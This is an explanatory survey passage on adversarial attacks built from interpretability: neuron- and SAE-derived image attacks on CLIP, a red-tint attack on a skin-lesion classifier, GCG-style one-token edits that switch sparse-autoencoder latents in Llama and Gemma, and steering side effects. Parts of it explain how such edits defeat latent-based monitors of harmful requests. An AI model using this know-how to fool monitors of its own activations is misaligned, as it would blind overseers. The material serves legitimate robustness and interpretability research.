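Moving an image's vector along $v$ makes "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely. From layers 8 to 10, the method takes the 100 neurons whose directions are most closely aligned with $v$, in either sense. It then gives each word $j$ a contribution score:

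$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle$$

The term $\langle v, r_n\rangle$ measures how far the neuron's direction favours "dog" over "cat", and $\gamma_{j,n}$ measures how much of the word is in that direction. Suppose one neuron has an alignment of 0.2 with $v$ and a coefficient of 0.5 for "elephant". It contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A second neuron with an alignment of −0.1 and a coefficient of −0.3 adds another 0.03, because "elephant" and "dog" again lie on the same side. "Elephant" was one of the words that the method associated with "dog".

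The remaining steps turn the words into pictures:

1. A program removes synonyms of "dog", and the 25 words with the highest scores form a list.
2. The language model LLaMA 3 writes 50 short captions. Each must contain the word "cat" and as many words from the list as possible, preferably objects and animals, but neither "dog" nor any synonym of it.
3. After a filter removes captions that break the rule, the researchers pick ten at random. A caption might put a cat next to an elephant.
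4. A text-to-image model, DeepFloyd IF, draws ten pictures from each caption, 100 in all.
5. A person discards any picture that contains a dog or lacks a cat.
6. CLIP chooses between "cat" and "dog", and the attack succeeds if it chooses "dog".

One sentence in the paper reverses the two classes, so the picture seems to show the wrong one. The order given here matches both the instructions to LLaMA 3 and the manual check. The discussion of limitations similarly uses "dog" by mistake in an example about birds and frogs.

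The manual check is necessary because an image generator can add an unrequested dog, which would make "dog" a reasonable answer from CLIP. But the check also means that the attack isn't fully automatic, and the result depends on a person's judgement of unclear pictures. To prevent bias, that person should not know how CLIP classified them.

### Success rates and the similar-word baseline

Gandelsman and colleagues tested pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and ran each experiment three times. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that fooled CLIP, with the standard deviation in brackets.

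| True class → wrong answer | Random neurons | Indirect effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 0.3 (0.5) | 6.3 (4.8) | 3.3 (0.9) | 22.7 (0.5) |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 (0.5) | 1.0 (1.4) | 5.0 (2.9) | 8.0 (4.5) |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 5.7 (0.9) |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 (1.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 1.3 (0.9) | 7.0 (4.5) |

For a fifth pair, horse to automobile, the second-order method fooled CLIP with 5.3 images (standard deviation 1.9).

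The three baselines differ from the main method only in where the words come from. The first uses 100 random neurons, and its near-zero rates show that CLIP rarely fails on these generated scenes just because they are cluttered. The second derives the words from indirect effects, which tests the researchers' choice of measure. The third, the similar-word baseline, uses no neurons, only the words whose text vectors best match $v$.

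The similar-word baseline matters most because it needs no interpretation of the image encoder. CLIP's text encoder is enough to find words closer to "deer" than to "dog". Some of them will name things that often appear near deer, and a picture full of those things might fool CLIP. If this worked as well as using second-order effects, analyzing the neurons would be unnecessary. Across the four pairs in the table, an average of 2.4 in 100 images based on similar words fooled CLIP, compared with 10.9 in 100 based on second-order effects. The neurons therefore seem to contain information about CLIP's mistakes that comparing word vectors misses.

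However, much of the advantage comes from dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the gap of 3 images is no larger than its standard error, so three runs are too few to distinguish the methods. Pictures drawn from the same caption resemble each other, so a few good captions can account for most of the successes in a run. This may explain why some of the standard deviations are so large.

Fewer than one in four images fooled CLIP even for the best pair, and only 5 to 8 in 100 did for the other four. These low rates are a minor problem for an attacker, who at 7% needs to generate about 14 images for each success and doesn't have to run any optimisation. They matter more to an engineer trying to predict CLIP's errors, because a rule such as "CLIP confuses ships with cars when these objects are present" will usually be wrong about the next picture.

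Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the rates are low partly because they analysed each neuron separately, while in a real image one neuron's activity can prevent another from activating. They also ignored that a neuron can change the attention patterns of later heads.

CLIP is easier to fool when it has only two classes to choose from, as it did with the apple labelled "iPod". If the choices were "cat", "dog" and "elephant", CLIP might choose "elephant" for a picture of a cat with an elephant, which would not be much of a mistake.

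Each caption also contains several suspicious words, so a successful image doesn't show which word misled CLIP. The researchers made heatmaps of the parts of the image that favoured the wrong class, and in their examples the unrelated objects contributed most and the true object least. Switching off the shared neurons and checking whether CLIP's answer changes would test the explanation more directly. Pasting real elephants into photographs of cats would test whether the weakness extends beyond generated images. Gandelsman and colleagues also showed examples with traffic signs, such as a stop sign that CLIP labels as a yield sign, and proposed training CLIP on the generated images to make it more robust.

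### Attributing one answer to the latents of a sparse autoencoder

The neuron attack starts with two classes and predicts which objects will make CLIP confuse them. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) started instead with photographs that CLIP already matched too closely to the wrong class name, and looked for the latents responsible. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, had trained an SAE on CLIP and found that removing its latents affected classification. One of their latents activated on images containing the written word "MILK".

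Dreyer and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 30,000 latents, of which 64 can be active at once, on the class token after the last layer. A simple way to judge a latent is to compare its direction with the text vector for a class, a technique known as the logit lens. But this gives the same score for every image, even those where the latent is inactive. To measure its part in a particular answer, they asked how much the similarity $y$ between image and text would fall if the latent's value $a_j$ were zero. They approximated this as

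$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

A latent's relevance is approximated by multiplying its value by its gradient, so a latent with value 2 and a gradient of 0.03 has a relevance of 0.06. Carter and colleagues used the same rule for their atlas, but here it is applied to one latent at a time. The approximation saves computation because one backward pass gives the gradient for every latent, while testing the latents properly would take a separate run of the model for each.

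Because CLIP compares the angles of vectors, the relevance depends on the rest of the image. If one ignores a small constant in the model's normalisation step, then

$$R_j \propto a_j\big(\cos(v_j,t) - y\,\cos(v_j,x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $t$ are the vectors of the image and the text, and $v_j$ is the latent's direction in the same space. The first cosine is the logit lens score. The second term corrects for what the latent does to the image vector as a whole. Suppose $y$ is 0.3 and the latent's cosine with the text is 0.2. If its cosine with the image is 0.5, the bracket is 0.05 and the latent helps the match. If that cosine is 0.8, the bracket is −0.04. Increasing the latent would then weaken the match, even though its direction points partly towards the text.

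To check the scores, the researchers deleted the ten most relevant latents one at a time and recorded how quickly the similarity to the correct class name fell. They also started with no active latents and restored the most relevant ones first. The gradient method did well on both tests. Multiplying a latent's value by its logit lens score did about as well for deletion but often worse for restoration, where interactions between latents matter more. A latent's value alone was a poor guide to its relevance, since some highly active latents contributed nothing to the similarity or even reduced it.

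The labels are less certain than the attributions. The researchers took the images that activated each latent most and had another CLIP model, MobileCLIP-S2, choose the best-fitting label. They acknowledge that this model may share the biases they were looking for. Most latents also lacked a clear visual theme, although the more strongly active ones tended to be easier to interpret.

### Failures found by looking for unusual relevance

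Dreyer and colleagues looked for failures in a CLIP model called ViT-B/16, using a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs. For each class, they calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j$ of every latent's relevance on about 200 photographs of that class. They then collected photographs of other things that nevertheless scored highly for the class name, and calculated

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\hat\sigma_j}.$$

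Suppose a latent for construction machinery has a mean relevance of 0.01 on photographs of cranes (the birds), with a standard deviation of 0.005. If its relevance is 0.04 on a photograph of a building site, $z$ is 6. The researchers flagged latents with a score above 3 and at least ten activations, and inspected them by hand. They identified 232 failures of four kinds:

- 76 came from words with several meanings, such as "crane".
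- 78 came from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", where a picture may fit one word but not the whole name.
- 21 came from writing in the image, the weakness behind typographic attacks.
- 57 were spurious correlations, in which CLIP relied on something that merely tends to accompany the class.

Nobody altered these photographs, so they aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. Ambiguous wording also contributes to two thirds of the failures. If a user types only "crane", a photograph of a construction crane is a good match, and a person might choose it too.

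For each failure, the researchers measured how well CLIP could separate photographs of the true class from the misleading ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a random photograph of the true class scores higher than a random misleading one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They also included 50 spurious correlations that other researchers had found in ImageNet.

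They then tried to fix the failures by changing the text. They used the full class name instead of a shortened one, put the class name into templates such as "an image of a ...", or did both. The table shows the change in AUC, with its standard error in brackets.

| Kind of failure | Fuller names | Templates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | +0.135 (0.028) | +0.020 (0.032) | +0.151 (0.028) |
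| Compound names | +0.060 (0.020) | −0.001 (0.022) | +0.055 (0.021) |
| Writing in the image | +0.068 (0.038) | +0.063 (0.033) | +0.117 (0.033) |
| Misleading correlations | −0.001 (0.011) | −0.002 (0.011) | −0.005 (0.012) |

These results support the diagnoses, because fuller names help most when the supposed cause is an ambiguous word and do nothing when CLIP relies on a misleading part of the image. An engineer with only a list of misclassified photographs would not know which failures a better name can fix.

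The researchers also trained ordinary linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, without using class names. These classifiers were less affected by ambiguity and by writing in the image, but were more vulnerable to spurious correlations. A classifier trained on one collection of photographs can learn patterns that happen to hold only in that collection, whereas the text vectors come from CLIP's much broader training.

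### A red tint and skin cancer

The best test of a prediction in this work involves a medical classifier. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions, using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of such lesions. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background. The researchers inferred that the classifier treated redness as a sign that a lesion was harmless.

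If so, making a picture redder should cause the classifier to miss melanomas. Doubling the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum brightness, reduced accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier therefore missed about twice as many melanomas. This is a feature-level attack on the input, unlike the failures on ImageNet, and it is universal because the same change applies to every picture.

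The researchers formed the hypothesis from the latents before altering the pictures, and both changes in accuracy go in the predicted direction. However, the alteration is large and also makes the pictures brighter. Doubling the green or blue values instead would show whether the effect comes from redness or from any strong change of colour.

The researchers also used the latent to reduce this weakness. To get a direction for redness, they took the average vector of harmless lesions on which the latent was strongly active and subtracted the average for those on which it was weakly active. While training a new classifier, they moved each image's vector a random distance along this direction, which made redness an unreliable clue. The same tint then reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before. The latent also became weak evidence for melanoma, which is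 medically reasonable if the redness is in the lesion itself.

### Transfer to other CLIP models

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their adversarial images only on the model they had analysed, OpenAI's ViT-B-32. They repeated their measurements of second-order effects on a larger CLIP model trained on different data, but didn't test the images on it, so it is unknown whether the attack transfers to other models.

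One reason to expect some transfer between models is that CLIP models learn from image captions on the web, so if captions associate two concepts, several models may learn the same association. Another is that different networks can develop similar neurons, according to earlier findings cited by Gandelsman and colleagues. But two concepts may also share a neuron by accident in one training run and be separate in another model. Mu and Andreas saw both outcomes in their blue water and igloo examples.

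Dreyer's group did run such a test with their natural photographs. They found the failures on a ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-XL, then measured the AUC on other models. One larger model had the same training data, while others were trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B or DFN-5B. The photographs caused problems for these models too, though less for the larger ones. This result is more informative than the one for ViT-B/16, because the researchers had selected the photographs that ViT-B/16 scored too highly.

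These failures might be expected to transfer to other models, because "crane" has two meanings whichever captions a model is trained on. Transfer is harder to predict for the elephant that makes a cat look like a dog, since people don't confuse those words and a shared neuron may be the only link. Neither group compared its images with pixel-level attacks on the same set of models, so their results don't show which kind transfers better.

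## One-token edits that switch sparse autoencoder latents

Dreyer and colleagues used latents to explain CLIP's mistakes, and the auditing agent in *AuditBench* used them as clues to hidden behaviours. Both uses depend on each latent responding consistently to the same concept. Li and colleagues tested this with attacks that changed one token of a text to switch latents on or off. They then checked whether the language model still represented the text's general topic. The final version of their paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

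The added token often makes no sense in context, as in other token-level attacks. The attack is feature-level only because it targets a latent, which people can usually describe.

### Two optimization problems

Let $x_1$ be the original text and $x_1'$ the edited text, with latent values $z_1$ and $z_1'$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to disturb the latents as much as possible within a limit $\epsilon_x$ on the number of edits:

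$$\max_{x_1'\,:\ d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon_x}\ d_z(z_1, z_1')$$

In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses an unrelated text $x_2$, with latent values $z_2$, and tries to make the edited text produce similar latents:

$$\min_{x_1'\,:\ d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon_x}\ d_z(z_1', z_2)$$

The distance $d_x$ is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The published experiments allowed one edit.

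The distance $d_z$ depends on whether the attacker wants to change the whole population of latents or a single one. For the whole population, let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of the $k$ most active latents on the two texts. The distance falls as the sets overlap more:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad d_z = 1 - \text{overlap}$$

Li and colleagues set $k$ to the number of latents that are active on $x_2$. If $k$ is 4 and the two texts share two of their top four latents, the overlap is 50%. The measure doesn't weight latents by how active they are, so losing the weakest of the four lowers the overlap as much as losing the strongest.

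For a single latent, $d_z$ is 1 if the latent is on for one text and off for the other, and 0 otherwise. In the untargeted version, the attacker tries to switch off the latents that are most active on the original text, or switch on the least active ones. In the targeted version, the attacker tries to switch on latents that are active on $x_2$ but not $x_1$, or switch off latents active on $x_1$ but not $x_2$.

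### Why a small change can switch a latent

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each latent's raw value is the projection of the activation vector onto the latent's direction, and the latent switches on when this value exceeds 1.8. The table shows what happens when the activation vector moves from (1.2, 1.6) to (0.9, 1.85).

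| Latent's direction | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.20 (off) | 0.90 (off) |
| (0, 1) | 1.60 (off) | 1.85 (on) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 (on) | 2.02 (on) |

The vector has moved by 0.39, about a fifth of its length, which is more than it takes to switch on the second latent. Raising the second coordinate by slightly over 0.2 would have been enough. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent's output jumps from 0 to 1.85. Someone looking only at the active latents would conclude that a new concept had appeared in the text.

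The projection onto the third direction has hardly changed, so a simple classifier using that projection would give nearly the same output before and after the edit. The set of active latents can therefore change while other measurements of the same activations stay nearly the same.

A real SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so on any given text some of them are probably close enough to the threshold for a small change to switch them on or off. In a TopK SAE, an equally small change can make a latent just outside the top $k$ replace one just inside it.

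### Token search without a usable gradient

The overlap is a count that changes only when a latent enters or leaves the top $k$, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. Tokens make the search harder still, because an attacker can replace one but can't move it slightly in a useful direction.

Li and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that other researchers had developed to find text that makes language models give harmful answers. They used a smooth substitute for the overlap to suggest tokens, and the overlap itself to choose between them. The search repeats four steps:

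1. Compute the raw latent values $\tilde{z}$, before the SAE sets most of them to zero. The cosine similarity between the raw values of two texts changes smoothly, so it has a useful gradient.
2. Calculate how this similarity would change as the token's embedding moves, and list the 300 replacement tokens that look most promising.
3. Pick 200 candidates at random from the list, put each into the text, and run the language model and the SAE.
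4. Keep the candidate with the best overlap, provided that it beats the current text.

For a single latent $t$, the smooth substitute is

$$\log \frac{\exp(\tilde{z}_t)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{z}_j)},$$

which rises as the latent gains on the others. The search then judges candidates by the latent's rank among all the latents. Its on/off status would be less useful, because a latent that climbs from 10,000th place to 500th is still off but has come closer to switching on.

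The targeted attack on the whole population ran for 30 rounds, and the others ran for 10. Even in 30 rounds, the search tests at most 6,000 of the more than 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary at each position, so a failed search doesn't prove that no token would have worked.

For a text of $n$ tokens, Li and colleagues ran $n$ attacks that each replaced one token, plus one attack that added a token at the end, and averaged the results. A real attacker would use only the best position, so these averages understate what one edit can do.

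### Models, texts and success rates

The experiments covered Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents. The pairs of texts came from four sources:

- harmful instructions from AdvBench, paired with harmless ones
- AG News headlines about business, paired with headlines about sport
- positive film reviews from SST2, paired with negative ones
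- generated sentences about art and the humanities, paired with sentences about science and technology.

For each combination of model, SAE and source, they chose 200 pairs with an initial overlap below 30%, or below 35% for the smallest model. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the latents at the final token, where the model should be about to predict the topic.

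For Gemma 2 9B on AdvBench, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. The untargeted attack reduced overlap with the original from 100% to 20–30%. The attack could manipulate over 60% of the chosen latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. Other models and texts showed similar trends.

The edits consistently failed only at switching on the latents that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues think most of these are dead latents, which no input can activate.

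The percentages for single latents depend heavily on which latents the researchers chose. The first version of the work, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), gives a separate figure for each goal. The table shows the effect of replacing one token in the sentences about art, averaged over all positions.

| Goal | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
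| Untargeted: fall in overlap with the original | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Targeted: relative rise in overlap with the other text | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| Untargeted: least active latents switched on | 0% | 0% |
| Untargeted: most active latents switched off | 34.3% | 32.6% |
| Targeted: chosen latents switched on | 59.2% | 61.3% |
| Targeted: chosen latents switched off | 86.4% | 84.8% |

The attack switched off about 85% of the latents in the targeted test but only a third in the untargeted one. Every latent chosen for the targeted test is off for $x_2$, so at least one text leaves it inactive. The untargeted test takes the most active latents, and some of these may be active on almost any input. One reason may be the words that follow every text, since a latent that responds to them would stay on regardless of what the attacker did.

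Overlap with the unrelated text also rose much less in the first version than in the published one, although both used the same search settings for replacing one token. Different texts may explain some of the gap. The published version also kept only pairs that started with low overlap, and almost any edit might make an unusually dissimilar pair somewhat more alike. A control that inserts random tokens would show how much of the rise depends on the search.

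Some of the published edits change a latent's rank by a large amount. In a request for instructions on stealing from a store, replacing the last word with a percent sign and a bracket moved one latent from 5th place to 53,728th. Ranks may exaggerate the change, because the raw values of thousands of inactive latents are probably close together, but the latent was clearly among the strongest before the edit.

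In the first version, Li and colleagues' attack worked at every depth they tried. In Llama 3 8B, adding up to three tokens raised the overlap with the unrelated text from 41.7% to 57.9% at layer 10, and from 21.4% to 51.8% at layer 30. Untargeted attacks became more effective in deeper layers. Moving a monitor to another layer would therefore not have avoided the problem.

### Probes on the same activations

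The SAE would be working correctly if its latents changed because the language model now represented a different topic. To check whether the model's representation had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property directly from the model's activations. The four properties were whether a request is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a review is positive, and whether a sentence is about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts.

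They then tested each probe on 600 edited texts. The share of texts in which the probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 points for harmful requests. A monitor based on such a probe would have recognised nearly as many harmful requests after the edits as before. However, the search had optimised the tokens against the SAE, and an attacker who knew about the probe could optimise them against the probe instead.

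The probes are a coarse test, since a harmful request usually remains harmful after one word changes. They don't show whether the model still represents finer details, such as the kind of crime. An SAE computes its latents from the activations alone, so the activations must have changed whenever a latent switched. According to the paper's abstract, the attack has no notable effect on the model's activations, but four probes can't support a claim that broad.

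A better test would be to train a probe for the same concept as the latent under attack. If the probe still detected the concept after the latent had switched off, the activations would still contain the concept and the latent would have missed it.

Li and colleagues used another check in the first version, in which each model completed the sentence "The previous sentence is about" and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the completions before and after the attack had the same main topic. For one-token edits, GPT-4.1-mini found no significant difference in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and texts. Longer additions caused slightly more changes. After the attack added words about differential geometry to a sentence about a civil rights statue, Gemma 2 9B gave the topic as the geometry of curves and surfaces, so it would have been correct for latents for mathematics to switch on.

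### Synonyms and the meaning of one edit

As a control, Li and colleagues measured how much a harmless edit changes the latents. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original latents fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, and none of the chosen latents switched on or off.

Synonym substitution, the control, accounts for a sizable part of the attack's effect on the whole set of active latents. The search reduced overlap by 70 to 80 percentage points, compared with about 30 for a synonym. This comparison somewhat favours the attack, because it sets the best of many candidates against the average of 50 synonyms. A monitor that compares whole sets of active latents would be unreliable even without an attacker, since ordinary rewording displaces nearly a third of them.

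The targeted results look more serious when compared with the same control. After the attack, a text's overlap with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points lower than its overlap with a copy of itself with one word replaced by a synonym.

In the first version's untargeted tests on single latents, synonyms had a 0% success rate, compared with about a third for the search. The 60% and 90% figures come mainly from the targeted tests, which had no synonym control. The control's 0% for switching latents on is uninformative because the search also scored 0% on those latents. For switching latents off, the control shows that the search had an effect that ordinary synonyms don't.

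The experiments also depend on the assumption that a small number of edits means a small change in meaning. Li and colleagues write it as

$$L_1\, d_x(x_i,x_j) \le d_c(x_i,x_j) \le L_2\, d_x(x_i,x_j),$$

where $d_c$ is the distance between the meanings of two texts and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. On the right, one edit can change the meaning by at most $L_2$. For any finite collection of texts, some value of $L_2$ is large enough to make this true, so the assumption is useful only if $L_2$ is small. But inserting "not" is also one edit. The left side causes the opposite problem. Rewriting a sentence in different words might take ten edits, and the assumption then requires the meaning to change by at least $10L_1$, even if a reader would notice no difference.

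Many of the successful edits change the headline's meaning. The headlines have about 5 to 10 tokens, so one token can be a fifth of the text. When "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj rose from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" is common in American sports reporting, so the new headline could plausibly be about sport, and it would then be correct for latents that respond to sport to switch on.

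Other edits are harder to explain in this way. In a request about insider trading, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum", a cryptocurrency, doubled the overlap with a question about analogue watches. Adding "MyBatis", a programming tool, to a request for a threatening letter reduced overlap with the original to 20.2%. The rest of the request was unchanged, so the drop is hard to explain even though a latent for software might reasonably respond to "MyBatis".

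A latent has made an error only if a person would disagree with it, according to the definition of an adversarial example. Li and colleagues didn't ask people whether the affected latents' concepts were still present. Asking them would separate real failures from latents that correctly responded to a change in the text.

The most convincing examples come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of labelled latents. One latent was associated with words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled", although a person would read the verb in the same way. But the latent had also been active on "radio" and "post" in the original sentence, so a label based on the verbs was already incomplete before the attack.

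### Transfer to another model

Li and colleagues tested whether edits made for one model also affect another. They ran the edited text through the second model and its own SAE, and compared the result with that model's latents for the original or target text. The attacks still had an effect, but a notably smaller one. The first version of the paper gives these figures for replacing one token:

| Attack made on | Tested on | Fall in overlap with the original | Relative rise in overlap with the target |
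|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 84.6% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 44.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B | 79.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 18.9% |

About half of each effect transferred, but the synonym control makes the untargeted result less impressive. In the published version, which used SAEs of the same size but a different mixture of texts, a synonym reduced overlap by about 31% on Gemma 2 9B and 34% on Llama 3 8B. Most of the transferred effect could therefore come from changing any word at all. Random words would probably displace more latents than synonyms do, so a random-word control might show that the search added little. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a different kind of transfer: how inserting an SAE into a model changes how well token attacks carry over to it.

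There was no such test for single latents, because nobody knows which latent in the second model to check. The problem arises even within one model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They matched latents one to one to maximize similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. An attack on one latent might therefore have no matching latent to transfer to in a second SAE for the same model.

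The answer also depends on what makes two latents "the same". Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but activate in exact proportion to each other. For an attack that switches latents, comparing activation patterns is more relevant than comparing directions. It is also easier to do between models, because their activation spaces have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions.

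A dictionary that several models share would provide the missing counterparts. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one for four language models of about a billion parameters each, each from a different family. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training encourages a given latent to represent the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. Its latents' activations are also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of separate SAEs whose latents are matched after training.

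With such a dictionary, a researcher could find an edit that switches a latent in one model and check whether it also switches that latent in the other three. If only one model is affected, the switch would probably come from that model or its encoder. A switch in all four could reflect a change in the text's meaning, a weakness the models share, or a fault the encoders share because they were trained together.

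### A fault in the model or in the dictionary

Li and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the SAEs, because the probes and the models' own summaries changed little. Studies without an adversarial token search support part of this explanation. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

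People who didn't know where the texts came from judged a sample of texts that had failed to activate sparse autoencoder latents. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating texts. The latents therefore missed texts that people thought should have activated them. The one-token attack has no such human check.

Tian and colleagues also found that latents in larger dictionaries are less reliable on average. The language model was the same, so the difference must come from the dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one. This is why the latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short".

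Training the dictionary differently can reduce such faults. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, randomly replaced tokens during training to break up words that usually occur together. This reduced absorption and improved results on unfamiliar data. If an SAE retrained this way on the same language model also resisted one-token attacks, that would be strong evidence that the original dictionary caused the vulnerability.

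In other cases, the label is wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. For each latent, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few into text without reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model, layer and texts. That range includes small effects. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the latents responded strongly.

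Gemini 3 Pro then examined 248 of the latents that hadn't responded to the inserted words. It guessed what each latent detected, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to. It found counterexamples of both kinds for every latent and classified none as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

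These paraphrases preserved the meaning but nearly turned off the latents, whereas the synonyms in the earlier control switched none. The paraphrase test was stronger because Gemini could rewrite a whole passage and had up to ten attempts guided by the results, while GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word without seeing the latents. So the synonym result doesn't show that a latent is stable under rewording in general.

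The two methods also differ in how well their results predict a latent's behavior on new text. If a latent responds to phrases that open an explanation, we can predict that it will switch on for a new sentence containing such a phrase. An edit that adds "MyBatis" to a threatening letter gives no comparable rule. Li and colleagues suggest using their attacks to find and filter out unreliable latents. This could work even when nobody can explain why a token has its effect, because it requires only knowing which latents switch.

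## Steering a model along dictionary directions

Steering tests more directly whether a labelled direction affects the output, because it changes the model's activations themselves, whereas the one-token edits changed latents through the text.

### Adding a direction or clamping a latent

The simplest method adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector. In Duan (2026), *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, the formula is

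$$h' = h + \alpha d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of latent $f$ and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way.

The other common method is clamping, which fixes the latent's value at a chosen number $c$. The SAE encodes the activation vector, the researcher replaces the latent's value $z_f$ with $c$, and the decoder converts the result back into an activation vector. Because the SAE only approximates $h$, researchers often add back the error $h-\hat h$, so that the edit is the only change. The result is

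$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\,d_f.$$

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of the direction, but the multiple depends on how active the latent already was. Clamping a latent at 12 adds 12 times the direction where the latent was off and subtracts 3 times the direction where its value was 15. Duan avoided clamping because the same setting can strengthen a latent in one context and weaken it in another.

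### Side effects of a push

Pushing along one direction also changes the readout of every direction that overlaps with it. For a second latent $g$, the projection after the push is

$$d_g^\top h' = d_g^\top h + \alpha\,(d_g^\top d_f).$$

If $d_f$ and the readout direction of $g$ both have length one and their cosine is 0.3, adding 10 units along $d_f$ raises the readout of $g$ by 3. Superposition causes the same interference in ordinary activations, but here the person steering controls its size. Most pairs of directions overlap much less. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the same addition would change the readout by about 0.16. But a dictionary contains tens of thousands of latents, and some will have directions close to the one being steered.

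Later layers then process the altered activations. Duan approximates the change in a latent $j$ of a later layer, with value $u_j$, as

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla_h u_j(h)^\top d_f.$$

The gradient replaces the second direction. Because the gradient depends on $h$, the same push can have different side effects in different contexts.

To test whether side effects are predictable, Duan steered 300 latents in each of four language models. Duan measured how consistently each push changed the output and how many later latents it disturbed, relative to its effect on the output. Statistics collected before any steering, such as how closely neighbouring directions crowd a latent's own, predicted both measures better than the latent's frequency or strength alone. Crowding was the best predictor only in GPT-2-small, so overlap between decoder directions is probably only part of the explanation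 in the other models. The predictions were weakest in Gemma-2-2B.

### Edits that change what a vision model reports

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used SAE latents to form a hypothesis about a prediction, then edited the latents to test it. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of a CLIP image encoder, and a linear classifier to identify bird species. When they selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay, they found a latent that activated on blue feathers in other photographs. Reducing this latent changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

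They ran a similar test on DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and used it to label each part of a scene. When they suppressed a latent for sand everywhere in a photograph of a beach, the "sand" labels became "earth, ground" and "water", and the labels on the rest of the picture hardly changed.

Both results are easy to describe, and a person could have predicted them from the latent's label. No one could have predicted the new species from a random change to the activations. However, Stevens and colleagues found the latents by hand and relied on individual examples rather than success rates. In the beach experiment, only one layer of DINOv2 came after the edit, so side effects had little chance to build up.

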